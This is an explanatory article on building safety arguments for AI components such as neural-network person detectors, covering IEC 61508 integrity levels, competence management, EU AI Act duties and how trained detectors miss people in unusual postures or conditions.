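# Competence and Justification in Safety Arguments for AI Components

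## What a safety argument is and why AI components strain it

A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write these arguments for safety-related systems, such as railway signalling or the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, which must work correctly to keep the risk of harm to people acceptably low. The methods for justifying these systems were developed for electronics and software that engineers had designed piece by piece. Engineers now also use neural networks and language models in these systems, often models that somebody else trained, and several of the older methods do not work on them.

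Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a factory where people also walk, and it must stop for them. A laser scanner, a conventional safety device, covers the area directly ahead and triggers the brakes if anything comes too close. To cover a wider area, the vehicle also has a camera, and the manufacturer's engineers downloaded a neural network to detect people in its images. Unlike the scanner, whose behavior someone specified, the network has no written description of what a person in this factory looks like.

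### Hazard, risk and the safety case

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The vehicle's hazard is its moving mass. The hazardous event is the vehicle driving into somebody, and the risk depends on how often people cross its route and how badly a collision would hurt them.

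Risk cannot be reduced to zero, so the standard vocabulary defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that somebody then has to decide what is acceptable. British law's test, known as ALARP, is that those responsible must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". They have to take a further precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. So even if the vehicle met a numerical target, its makers would also have to explain why they did not fit, say, a second scanner.

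A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe state or keeps it there. When a person is in the vehicle's path or about to enter it, the safety function is to brake to a standstill before contact. This description does not mention cameras or networks. The IET guide recommends leaving out the technology because what the users need does not depend on how it is delivered.

A safety case consists of a safety argument and its evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which ties the justification to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". A claim might be that the vehicle stops before it hits a person in the main aisle. The evidence might be brake tests and the scanner's certificate. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, for instance because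 the scanner detects an obstacle at a greater distance than the vehicle needs to stop. Without that explanation, the assessor has the documents but no reason to conclude from them that the vehicle will stop in time.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators set the goal and left developers to show how they met it, on the theory that prescriptive rules fall behind in industries that change quickly. That makes the approach attractive for AI. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that it works as a way of regulating, and that it can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted this danger.

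### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and the standards for railways, process plants and machinery build on it. Engineers who follow it give each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how much risk the function has to remove. For functions that work continuously, or that the situation calls on at least once a year on average, Lundteigen gives these limits:

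| SIL | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent: less often than once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| 2 | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| 3 | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| 4 | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

For hardware that wears out, engineers can estimate such rates from failure records. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning that they are in the design and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". By convention, a team that has met all the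 requirements for a given SIL may instead claim the corresponding failure rate. The requirements themselves are based on industry's "experience and judgement".

When a supplier says that software is suitable for SIL 2, it means that its engineers used the methods the profession accepts for SIL 2. Usually nobody has observed the software running for a million hours, so if the accepted methods don't apply, the SIL 2 claim loses its basis.

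### How engineers justify conventional software

Justification begins with a full specification. Lundteigen uses the example of a requirement that the software shall trip a reactor on high pressure. In the architecture document, pressure readings arrive through a safety input module, a safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module sends the valve commands. The detailed design names the pressure sensor and the valve, and the card and channel to which each is wired. An engineer can trace any item in the design back to the requirement that led to it.

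Assessors check that every piece of code, design or test traces back to a safety requirement, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for people who judge software against the standard. Developers choose their methods from tables graded by safety integrity level (SIL). A strongly typed programming language, in which the compiler catches many mistakes, is "highly recommended" at all four levels. Automated checking of error-prone language features is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

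The tests come next, and they follow a validation plan that sets the input signals, expected outputs and pass criteria in advance. The plan has to cover every requirement and every mode of operation, including foreseeable misuse. Someone independent reviews the plan, which means another person at SIL 1, another department at SIL 2, and another organisation at SIL 3 and 4.

Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted software and preferred relays, whose behaviour they could follow and verify. Software faults could lie hidden for long periods, and there was no accepted best practice for avoiding them. The profession developed one, and IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. But that practice depends on someone being able to write down what the software should do.

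### What changes when behaviour comes from data

The IET guide uses the British government's definition of AI, which covers any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence. That is too broad for a safety argument because it may include a program that applies a few hundred rules written by experts, which engineers can specify, trace and test much like other software. An AI component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from rules written by engineers. The vehicle's person detector is an AI component, but the software that reads images from the camera is not.

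The trouble starts with the specification. No engineer can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a person. Training replaces the missing rule with examples, and National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the data as specifying what correct functioning is. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers therefore have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training images gets an answer between their labels. This is hard to ensure for some learning methods.

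Conventional specifications have gaps too. The IET guide gives the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which omits the case where a police officer waves the traffic through. With ordinary software, though, an engineer can trace what the system did back to the requirement behind it and find the missing case. A trained network's behaviour is spread over a very large number of numerical parameters, none of which can be traced to a requirement such as detecting a kneeling person. When the network misses a kneeling person, the engineer may be unable to say why, or which other cases it will miss.

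Engineers can still use the prescribed methods to develop the learning algorithm and the code that runs the finished network, but they cannot review the learned parameters as they would review code. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compares this kind of development with the activities that the standards expect and concludes that learning from a finite dataset cannot directly meet their requirements. One gap is inspection of the software's internals. Another is that no standard process exists for controlling risk while a model learns or relearns.

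That leaves testing, and the National Academies find that verification of large networks has to rely on it. The safety argument therefore depends more on tests, even though there is less to support them. A test of the reactor software confirms one written requirement, and an engineer can read the logic that handles the values between the tested ones. A test of the person detector gives an error rate on a sample of images, and that rate holds on the factory floor only to the extent that the sample resembles conditions there.

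Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose accepting this and treating the network as a statistical model. One works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the other for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They compare machine learning with fitting a straight line to points, and cite four well-known datasets whose summary statistics are practically identical, though plots show that the line suits only one of them. A good score can therefore hide a wrong model. They propose to treat the network's errors as random failures and count them toward the failure rate that the SIL allows. The safety argument would then include a number again. But nobody knows the true distribution of images of people in a factory, and their worked example assumes that the engineer already knows the true form of the data, which is why they label it "academic".

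Off-the-shelf AI adds a further difficulty because the team using it often has no access to the training data. The term covers any model or AI service that someone else made for general use and that a team builds into its product. Habli and colleagues distinguish models trained for a specific purpose from general-purpose ones, whose makers did not explicitly consider the final system. Off-the-shelf AI includes both a large language model that a product reaches over the internet and the vehicle's detector, which does only one job but whose makers did not know about this factory. If a model's training data are its specification, the vehicle's engineers lack the detector's specification because they do not have its training data.

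The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has rules for software that existed before the project. The team can show that the original developers followed the standard, that long use has proven the software, or that a later assessment of its development makes up for what was missing. A typical downloaded network does not fit any of these options well, and the 61508 Association says that an element with no evidence to support its assessment "cannot be used in a safety related system".

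### What the 2010 standard held about AI

Engineers often summarize the 2010 edition as allowing no AI above SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the rule in nearly those words, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the standard the same way. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the edition does not permit AI at all.

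The actual entry, in Table A.2 of Part 3 (the software part), is narrower and reads "Artificial intelligence / fault correction". The table grades this technique "not recommended" for SIL 2 to 4 and, as *AI at work* (2021) notes, "neither recommended nor not recommended" for SIL 1. The next row gives the same grade at SIL 2 to 4 to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Braband and Schäbe read the two rows together with the explanation in Part 7, which describes rather favourably AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supervises other equipment. They conclude that the drafters were thinking of AI as a reaction to faults in the control system, which would make that system unpredictable. A network whose normal function is to detect people is a different use of AI.

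A technique graded "not recommended" can still be used. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures*, which explains the corresponding tables in Part 2 (hardware), treats the grade as a requirement to document a rationale.

Braband and Schäbe have the better case on the wording, but that does not help the vehicle's engineers much. The standard is cautious partly out of concern for correctness against the specification, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify. A person detector does poorly on all of these, regardless of what the table entry was meant to cover. The 2010 edition did not forbid such a network but offered no way to justify one. The 2025 draft instead sorts AI into technology classes.

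### Why the people become part of the justification

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) comes from a German project on autonomous mobile robots, which are similar to the factory vehicle. It argues that the usual scheme, in which a rule determines the SIL and the SIL determines the measures, can hardly be applied to machine learning, and that developers should instead choose measures for each case and argue that they are sufficient. This seems right, but it gives the project team and the assessor much of the work that the standard used to do. Where a committee once decided which methods were good enough for SIL 2, the team now proposes an answer and the assessor has to decide whether to believe it.

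The IET guide found in 2024 that there was no generally agreed body of knowledge on what makes a sufficient process for assuring AI in safety functions, which leaves assessors with little to judge such a process against. Assessors of conventional software face this problem on a smaller scale when a developer substitutes another technique for a listed one, but nearly every technique used for an AI component is a substitute. When a developer makes a substitution, the 61508 Association expects the assessor to make sure that the new technique suits the requirement and the SIL. It also expects the validation plan to state who will do the work and what competence they have.

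Suppose two teams give an assessor identical detection results for the factory vehicle. On one team, the engineer who chose the test images had walked the site and included the night shift's dim lighting and people half hidden behind the loads they carry. Someone on the other team used the images that were easiest to get. To know how far to trust either set of results, the assessor has to find out who chose the images and what that person understood about the network and the factory.

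## How competence is defined, assessed and required

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines competence in *Why is competence important?* as the ability to carry out responsibilities and tasks "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". Doing so regularly matters because an engineer who once picked a good set of test images for the factory vehicle may have been lucky.

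HSE says that poor management of competence contributed to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery. In *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, Generowicz (2013) attributes at least 90% of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 to combinations of systematic failures rather than random equipment failure. Most systematic failures result from mistakes people make in specifying, designing, installing or operating the system. A trained network's errors are also systematic, and the people who choose and test the network are the ones with a chance to find them.

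### The 2007 model

*Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which HSE issued jointly with the IET and the British Computer Society, is the most detailed free account of how an organisation can show that its people are competent. It is guidance, not law, but a company that follows it will normally satisfy the British law that HSE enforces, and inspectors may cite it as good practice. HSE's website still lists it.

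Under the guidance, a competent person must know their field, the hazards and failures of the equipment they are responsible for, and their organisation's working practices. They must also communicate well with colleagues, and have "an appreciation of their own limitations" and a willingness to point them out. This last requirement may be the most valuable for an AI component, because nobody on the team can know all the ways the network fails.

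Under the model, an organisation examines the work before the people. It lists every activity that could affect safety, including what staff do in emergencies, and considers what would happen if somebody did each one badly. For the factory vehicle, the list might include choosing the test images, setting the score above which the network's output counts as a person, and cleaning the camera lens. At this point HSE also suggests looking for ways to depend less on competence. For example, if the vehicle would not start with a dirty lens, the cleaner's carefulness would matter less.

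The organisation then groups related activities into roles. Choosing the images and investigating cases where the network missed a person could form one role, perception tester, while lens cleaning would go to maintenance. Each role gets competence criteria, which are written statements of the knowledge, skills, experience and behaviour its activities require. The criteria should let an assessor decide clearly whether someone meets them. "Understands neural networks" is too vague for this, but "has found conditions missing from a test set on an earlier project, and can explain how" comes closer.

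HSE leaves the choice of criteria to the organisation, which can adopt a published set or write its own and should then try them out, for instance in a pilot study. An appendix to the guidance lists likely topics, from hazard analysis to decommissioning, including sensors and programming languages. The list omits training data and statistics, so a team that took its criteria from it alone could judge people competent for the perception tester's role without assessing their knowledge of either.

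Next, an assessor compares each person with the criteria for their role. The assessor and the person agree beforehand which criteria apply and in what context (industry, technology and SIL). The evidence should come from the person's actual performance and include earlier shortfalls. The record includes the criteria the person met, the context, any restrictions, how long the assessment remains valid and who made it.

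HSE illustrates this with an invented engineer, John Smith, who is being assessed for work on SIL 2 or 3 software for shutdown systems at chemical plants. Smith's evidence is a design for a controller that runs a sequence of operations in a car plant. Smith can identify the constraints on that design, such as checking the safety conditions in every state, and can show how it followed the organisation's procedures. The assessor records that Smith is an experienced software designer with "no specific expertise in shutdown system design". This record is useful because it shows a project manager the limits of Smith's competence.

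When the shortfall in competence is minor, the person may still do a very similar job with precautions such as closer supervision. The supervisor might check the results and take overall responsibility, while a development plan closes the gap through courses, mentoring or a placement with a specialised team. People should do only the safety-related work for which an assessor has found them competent, and HSE wants employers to give staff the power to refuse any other safety-related work.

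Supervision requires a supervisor who knows more than the person supervised. A machinery manufacturer that has just hired its first machine-learning engineer may have no such person. It can buy in expertise, but when companies outsource safety-related work, HSE warns them to retain "intelligent customer capability", meaning enough in-house knowledge to manage and oversee the contractor's work.

All this sits inside a competence management system, which has fifteen principles in four phases:

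| Phase | Principles | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | Decides which work activities to cover, according to their risk |
| Design | 2–3 | Sets the criteria and procedures, and puts a senior person in charge |
| Operate | 4–13 | Recruits, assesses, trains and assigns staff; monitors their work and responds to failures; covers managers, assessors and suppliers; keeps records and reacts to change |
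| Audit and review | 14–15 | Checks that the system achieves its aims, and improves it |

The effort put into assessing competence should be proportionate to the risk that incompetence would create. A small firm does not need a department for this, but it should assess the person who sets the detector's threshold more rigorously than the person who orders the pallets.

One operating principle that is easy to neglect is that the system applies to managers, up to the directors, because a decision on budget or schedule can affect safety as much as a design decision. Generowicz found that the underlying problems in major accidents tend to be managerial or organisational, while functional safety courses had addressed technologists almost exclusively.

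Under HSE's guidance, a company can bring a supplier's staff into its own competence system, satisfy itself that the supplier has an effective one, or divide the work between the two systems. HSE evidently had contractors in mind. The vehicle's engineers downloaded their network from people who may have no contract with them and have no reason to share their personnel records. The team therefore has no evidence about the competence of whoever trained the network, and must compensate with evidence about the network itself.

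### Why competence fades and may not transfer

HSE describes competence as a cycle. Someone who takes on a new task does not yet know what they cannot do. Training makes them aware of their limitations and then helps them overcome them. With practice the work becomes second nature, even in rare situations. The person can later become unaware of their limitations again, because good practice and technology have changed or because they have picked up bad habits in routine work. Monitoring of individuals and audits of the whole system are meant to detect this.

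With AI, people can need reassessment soon after they are found competent. Suppose an assessor finds a perception tester competent for three years, but after eight months the team replaces the network with a newer one that fails in different conditions. The tester is as skilled as before, but their knowledge of which images are difficult came from the old network, so they may go on testing for its weaknesses. HSE lists changes in tools, techniques, standards and published incidents among the events that should prompt an organisation to review its assessments. A new version of a downloaded network surely belongs on that list, and it seems safer to tie reassessment to such events than to rely on an expiry date.

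Competence also does not always carry over from one job to another. Connecting wires according to a diagram is much the same everywhere, so an assessor can certify it once. HSE contrasts this with an engineer who is competent to develop software for a vehicle's engine management system but may know little about how computer-controlled suspension can go wrong and what harm that can cause. HSE would not consider them fully competent to write suspension software for the same kind of vehicle until they had learned this.

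This problem affects both kinds of engineer who might work on the factory vehicle. An engineer who built person detectors for a photo app knows about neural networks but may never have had to consider the braking distance of a loaded vehicle. A machinery safety engineer understands braking distance well but may take a 99% detection rate on a public dataset as evidence that the detector will work well in the factory. HSE allows for competence requirements for a team as well as for its members. Here the team would need someone who can connect the two subjects, for instance by working out the distance at which a missed detection leads to a collision.

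### What IEC 61508 asks, and what the third edition adds

IEC 61508 covers competence in Part 1, under the management of functional safety. HSE quotes an early version of the clause, which applies to everyone involved in any stage of a safety-related system's life, including managers. They should have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications "relevant to the specific duties they have to perform". The organisation also has to document and assess their competence. The word "should" made this a recommendation, but the committee draft of the second edition, which HSE had in 2007, made it mandatory for anyone claiming compliance.

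Because competence is tied to "specific duties", not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety, as The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* explains. Someone who installs a pressure transmitter has to be competent at installing it. By the same reasoning, a person who labels images for the vehicle's test set must know whether a pair of legs visible under a pallet counts as a person, but doesn't need to know how to calculate a failure rate. The Association adds that the procedures must cover refreshing, updating and continuing to assess competence.

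Generowicz points out that the standard does not specify how to define or assess competence, and the 2007 guidance exists partly to fill that gap. The IET followed it in 2015 with a code of practice, which The 61508 Association says many people found daunting, and in 2022 with a gentler framework. The second edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is stricter than the first. According to the engineering company ABB (2015), it makes a previously advisory list of knowledge areas compulsory and requires organisations to have a procedure for managing competence and to assess competence periodically.

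IEC 61508 is a standard, not a statute, so on its own it binds only those who claim to comply with it or have promised a customer that they will. It still has legal weight. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and standards often describe the good practice that determines what this general duty requires in a particular case.

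Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC still had it in development in mid-November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains current until then.

IEC's summary of changes for the third edition lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people". The summary in IEC's February 2025 draft has no such entry, so a company that used that draft to prepare should check the competence clause again when the final text appears.

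Both summaries describe requirements for independence. A new annex, binding on anyone who claims conformity, sets minimum levels of independence for three kinds of work: verification, validation, and audit and assessment. Verification checks the output of each development stage against the requirements for that stage. Validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. Audit and assessment examine whether the team followed its procedures and whether the system is safe enough. exida, a certification company, also lists new requirements for audits.

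Requiring a more independent reviewer can make it harder to find a competent one. If another department must check a vehicle's detector, but the company's only two people who understand neural networks work in the department that developed it, the reviewer will be independent but unable to judge the work. The company then has to train someone or bring in an outside reviewer.

### Duties that apply to AI

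The EU's AI Act is a law that binds providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the running example, the vehicle's manufacturer would be the provider and the factory's owner would be the deployer. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), changed what the Act requires of people.

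Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The amended text, reproduced in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". This duty covers staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. Organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

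Compliance with Article 4 is close to useless as evidence in a safety argument. The 2007 model is meant to establish that a named individual has reached a specified level of competence, which Article 4 now expressly does not require. A manufacturer could comply in full and still have nobody able to judge the detector. The Bundesnetzagentur does warn that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results, and it recommends that organisations keep records of their actions.

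Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight, are more demanding, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, avoid over-relying on its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

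"Authority" is a good addition, since a shift supervisor who fully understands the vehicle but needs permission to stop it can oversee little. The Act does not define the necessary competence, so the deployer has to work it out, and the 2007 model gives a way to do that. A human overseer can do little in the last second before a collision but can help with slower problems. For example, a supervisor might notice that the vehicle brakes late for people in dark overalls and take it out of service.

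Whether these two articles apply to the vehicle depends on an annex to the Act that sorts EU product laws into two lists. If the AI is a safety component in a product on the first list, the full set of high-risk duties can apply, and the product's manufacturer counts as the provider even if someone else trained the model. For high-risk AI in products on the second list, only a few articles apply, and they do not include Articles 4, 14 and 26. The manufacturer therefore has to find out which list covers its vehicle. It has time to do so, because the amendments moved the start of the high-risk duties for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

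The Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement does not apply to those who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the vehicle's detector came with such a licence, the rule would not require its makers to give the engineers any information or access.

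ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives carmakers their own guidance. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which has less standing than a full international standard, and no law obliges a carmaker to use it. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which already calls on organisations to make sure that people's skills match their responsibilities. It has a chapter on managing AI safety, but according to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements on process or product. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project.

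The factory's owner may find more practical help in ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, a US standard for industrial mobile robots that is also voluntary. It focuses on what users must do to operate such robots safely from day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

Other sectors assign the duty differently. In aviation, EU law obliges organisations that maintain aircraft to establish and control the competence of their staff, to a standard agreed with the authority that oversees them. This resembles the 2007 model, with a regulator added. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 instead obliged manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person needed either a relevant degree and a year's experience in regulation or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience. An expert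 in regulation could meet this requirement without knowing anything about neural networks.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so defence organisations set their own rules. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. The directive is an internal policy that binds only the department. It is the only one of these three rules about knowledge of how an autonomous system behaves, and it addresses the people who use the system more than those who build it.

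### What certificates and courses show

Several bodies certify individuals in functional safety. Generowicz described the main schemes as they stood in 2013. TÜV Rheinland required its Functional Safety Engineers to have an engineering degree or equivalent and at least three years' experience in the field. Candidates typically took a three-day course and sat an examination on the fourth day. A rival scheme, the Certified Functional Safety Expert, required a score of at least 80% in an examination reputed to be difficult. The International Society of Automation offered certificates, which it said recognised only education.

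Generowicz answers "none of them" when asked which of these is the best measure of competence. This answer is more credible because Generowicz holds TÜV Rheinland's higher grade, Functional Safety Expert. An examination can show that a candidate understands the standard and can calculate a probability of failure, but it is not a practical way to find out whether they can get complete requirements from a customer, judge how far to trust failure data, or choose techniques that suit the job. The perception tester's work consists largely of tasks like these last three, with images in place of failure records.

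HSE holds that a certificate can reduce the effort of an assessment but cannot replace it. An employer should ask whether the examination came straight after the course, in which case it may have measured short-term memory, how far the examiners looked at real experience and behaviour, and how well the context and criteria match the job.

On its page *ISO/PAS 8800*, TÜV Rheinland advertises a two-day workshop on that document, with an optional third day on a related standard. The page also says that ISO/PAS 8800 "does not define any specific requirements" and that practice is not yet well enough established to serve as a guide. TÜV Rheinland sells help with the subject and so has an interest in making it sound difficult, but ISO's own introduction says much the same about detailed requirements. An engineer can learn useful vocabulary and the recommended stages of development at such a workshop.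 However, attending cannot show that the engineer applies accepted methods correctly if the profession has not yet settled on them. Bundesnetzagentur says that organisations can meet Article 4 of the AI Act with their own training and without external certification.

Assessment by the employer also has weaknesses, because the employer wants the project to go ahead and the only person able to assess the perception tester may be a colleague who chose the network. HSE asks for assessors who are free of conflicts of interest, as far as possible, and applies the whole competence system to them as well. Generowicz says that people who write competence criteria have often struggled to make them specific and objective enough that different assessors would reach the same result. Those criteria were for established trades, where everyone roughly agreed what good work looked like.

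A practical test would avoid some of these difficulties. The employer could give the candidate a detector with a documented weakness, such as missing people who are crouching, along with a camera and two days to find it. This would provide evidence of how the candidate performs in conditions close to the real ones, and of how they report what they had no time to check.

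## How AI components fail, and what an engineer must understand about it

An engineer who has two days to find a detector's weakness needs some idea of where to look. Conventional equipment usually fails in ways that provide one. For example, a camera with a broken cable delivers a black image, which a technician can trace back to the cable. But when a trained network fails to detect a person, its output often looks the same as if nobody were there.

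### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. The report separates the causes of AI failure from what it calls pathologies and symptoms. A cause is a problem in the data, algorithm or software that development and assurance failed to catch. A pathology is the faulty behaviour that results, and a symptom is an observable sign of it. These categories are applied roughly. For example, Adelard counts data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, as a pathology, though it looks more like a cause.

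Suppose the training images for the vehicle's detector included hardly any kneeling people. This cause produces a pathology in which the network gives kneeling people low scores. The vehicle's software ignores anything with a low score, so the log for an aisle with a kneeling person is identical to the log for an empty aisle, and there may be no symptom.

Adelard warns that some pathologies, such as "a wrong but highly plausible output", have no distinguishable symptom. Engineers who wait for symptoms will therefore miss these. To find them, engineers have to start from likely causes and look for the resulting behaviour, which requires knowing how each kind of failure arises.

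### Behaviour specified only by examples

The training images serve as the detector's specification, so the frequency of each kind of example matters. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the examples. If 2% of the people in the images are kneeling, a network that misses all of them can still find 98% of the people.

Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews building solar farms, has an image collection with about this proportion. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, sorted 3,762 automatically labelled people by posture and found 84 who were kneeling, squatting or bending low. The labelling software had probably made such people rarer in the collection, because it discarded anyone whose joints it could not locate with confidence. People in low postures passed this filter at 26% to 66% of the rate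 for people in other postures, depending on how the researchers identified low postures. The researchers had not yet checked the discarded examples by hand.

The researchers then tested a detector on simulated building sites. They fine-tuned YOLO11s, a small off-the-shelf network, on 200 public photographs of construction work. It found 54.6% of the simulated figures when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures, in the same places, were in postures from the collection. Crouching people take up less of the image, but this explained only part of the gap. Among 130 figures clear of crowds and image edges, the gap was 29 points, and it was still 18 after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of those in the other postures.

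A detector with more training would do better overall than this one, so the vehicle's engineers should not use these percentages, but the pattern still matters to them. The training images may barely cover a worker kneeling behind a pallet to cut its strapping. If people kneel as rarely in the test set as they do at work, missing them would hardly change the overall score. The safety argument therefore cannot rely on a single score for "detects people". Someone who knows the work in the factory has to list the postures that matter, and the tester has to report a result for each.

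### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data. Training determines the network's output on the training examples and, more loosely, on inputs that resemble them. On other inputs, the output is whatever the parameters happen to produce. An ordinary detector has no separate way to signal that an image is unfamiliar, so it returns an answer anyway.

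*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured this on YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf detector from the same family. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Many of the people in those photographs are small or partly hidden, and with a lower score threshold the detector would have found more of them but also raised more false alarms. On six sets of unusual images, it found an average of 29.1% of the people.

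That average makes things look worse than they are for a factory, because it includes cartoons (13.2%) and tattoos (9.5%). On images with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 66.1% of the people, slightly more than on the ordinary photographs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two experiments with less reassuring results. In one, fog made a detector worse at locating objects. In the other, a detector trained on one collection of street images was tested on a second collection, and most of its errors were missed objects. It seems that engineers cannot tell from the description of a condition whether it will harm a particular network, so they have to test the network under that condition.

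The detector also misses people in ordinary images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three standard methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs on the COCO photographs. After each method rejected the images it flagged, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining images, hardly more than before. A monitor trained specifically on the detector's misses raised this to 84.5%. A team that watches only for unfamiliar images will therefore overlook many of the misses.

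In the factory, the inputs could change if someone replaces the lamps or hangs a plastic strip curtain across a doorway. Adelard adds slow changes, such as a sensor degrading. It also points out that a performance claim depends on how often each kind of input occurs, as well as on the range of possible inputs. The engineers therefore cannot assume that a detection rate from a public dataset will hold in their operating domain, the range of conditions for which they argue that the vehicle is safe. "Indoors, with artificial light" is also an inadequate description of that domain.

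### Accidental cues

Training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the task. Adelard gives the example of a network meant to find anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples come from one hospital, the network may learn to detect that hospital's name printed on the image.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a 2025 study of detectors for self-driving cars, found that every detector missed significantly more pedestrians whose legs were aligned, as they are when someone stands still. Miss rates were also higher when any body joint was hidden, and the increase was largest when the lower body was hidden. One explanation is that the detectors rely partly on the shape of a stride. But the study measured an association, and people who stand still may differ from people who walk in other ways that affect detection.

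The simulated building sites give cleaner evidence, because Agarwal and colleagues could change one thing at a time. Before they changed any postures, they replaced the human figures with a different set and kept the positions, cameras and lighting the same. The detection rate rose by about 17 points, as much as it later fell when they changed the postures. Both sets of figures represented people, so the rise came from something about their appearance that was irrelevant to the task.

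On the factory floor, a person standing with feet together to read a label may be among the harder people to detect, and is also less likely to step out of the way. Clothing could be another cue. If everyone in the training images wears an orange vest, the network may have learned to detect vests and could miss a visitor in a grey coat. Testing on images of the regular staff would not reveal this problem, because a network that relies on vests scores as well on them as one that does not. The team cannot conclude from correct answers that the network recognises people, so it needs images that separate the person from the likely cues, such as images of the same worker with and without the vest.

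### Small changes in the input

An image of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour channels gives the network about 1.2 million numbers. Many of them slightly affect the final score, so changes that are hardly visible in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output. Adelard says the output of such a component is often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs". Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, but errors in AI components have turned up far from any boundary a tester would have thought to check.

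Changes of this kind can occur naturally. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts from camera images whether a situation is safe. On a measure of how well it ranked the cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the network scored 0.944 on ordinary images, 0.774 on blurred ones and 0.676 on dark ones. Dark and blurred images can also count as out-of-distribution inputs, and the boundary between the two problems is not sharp, but neither change added or removed anything in the scene.

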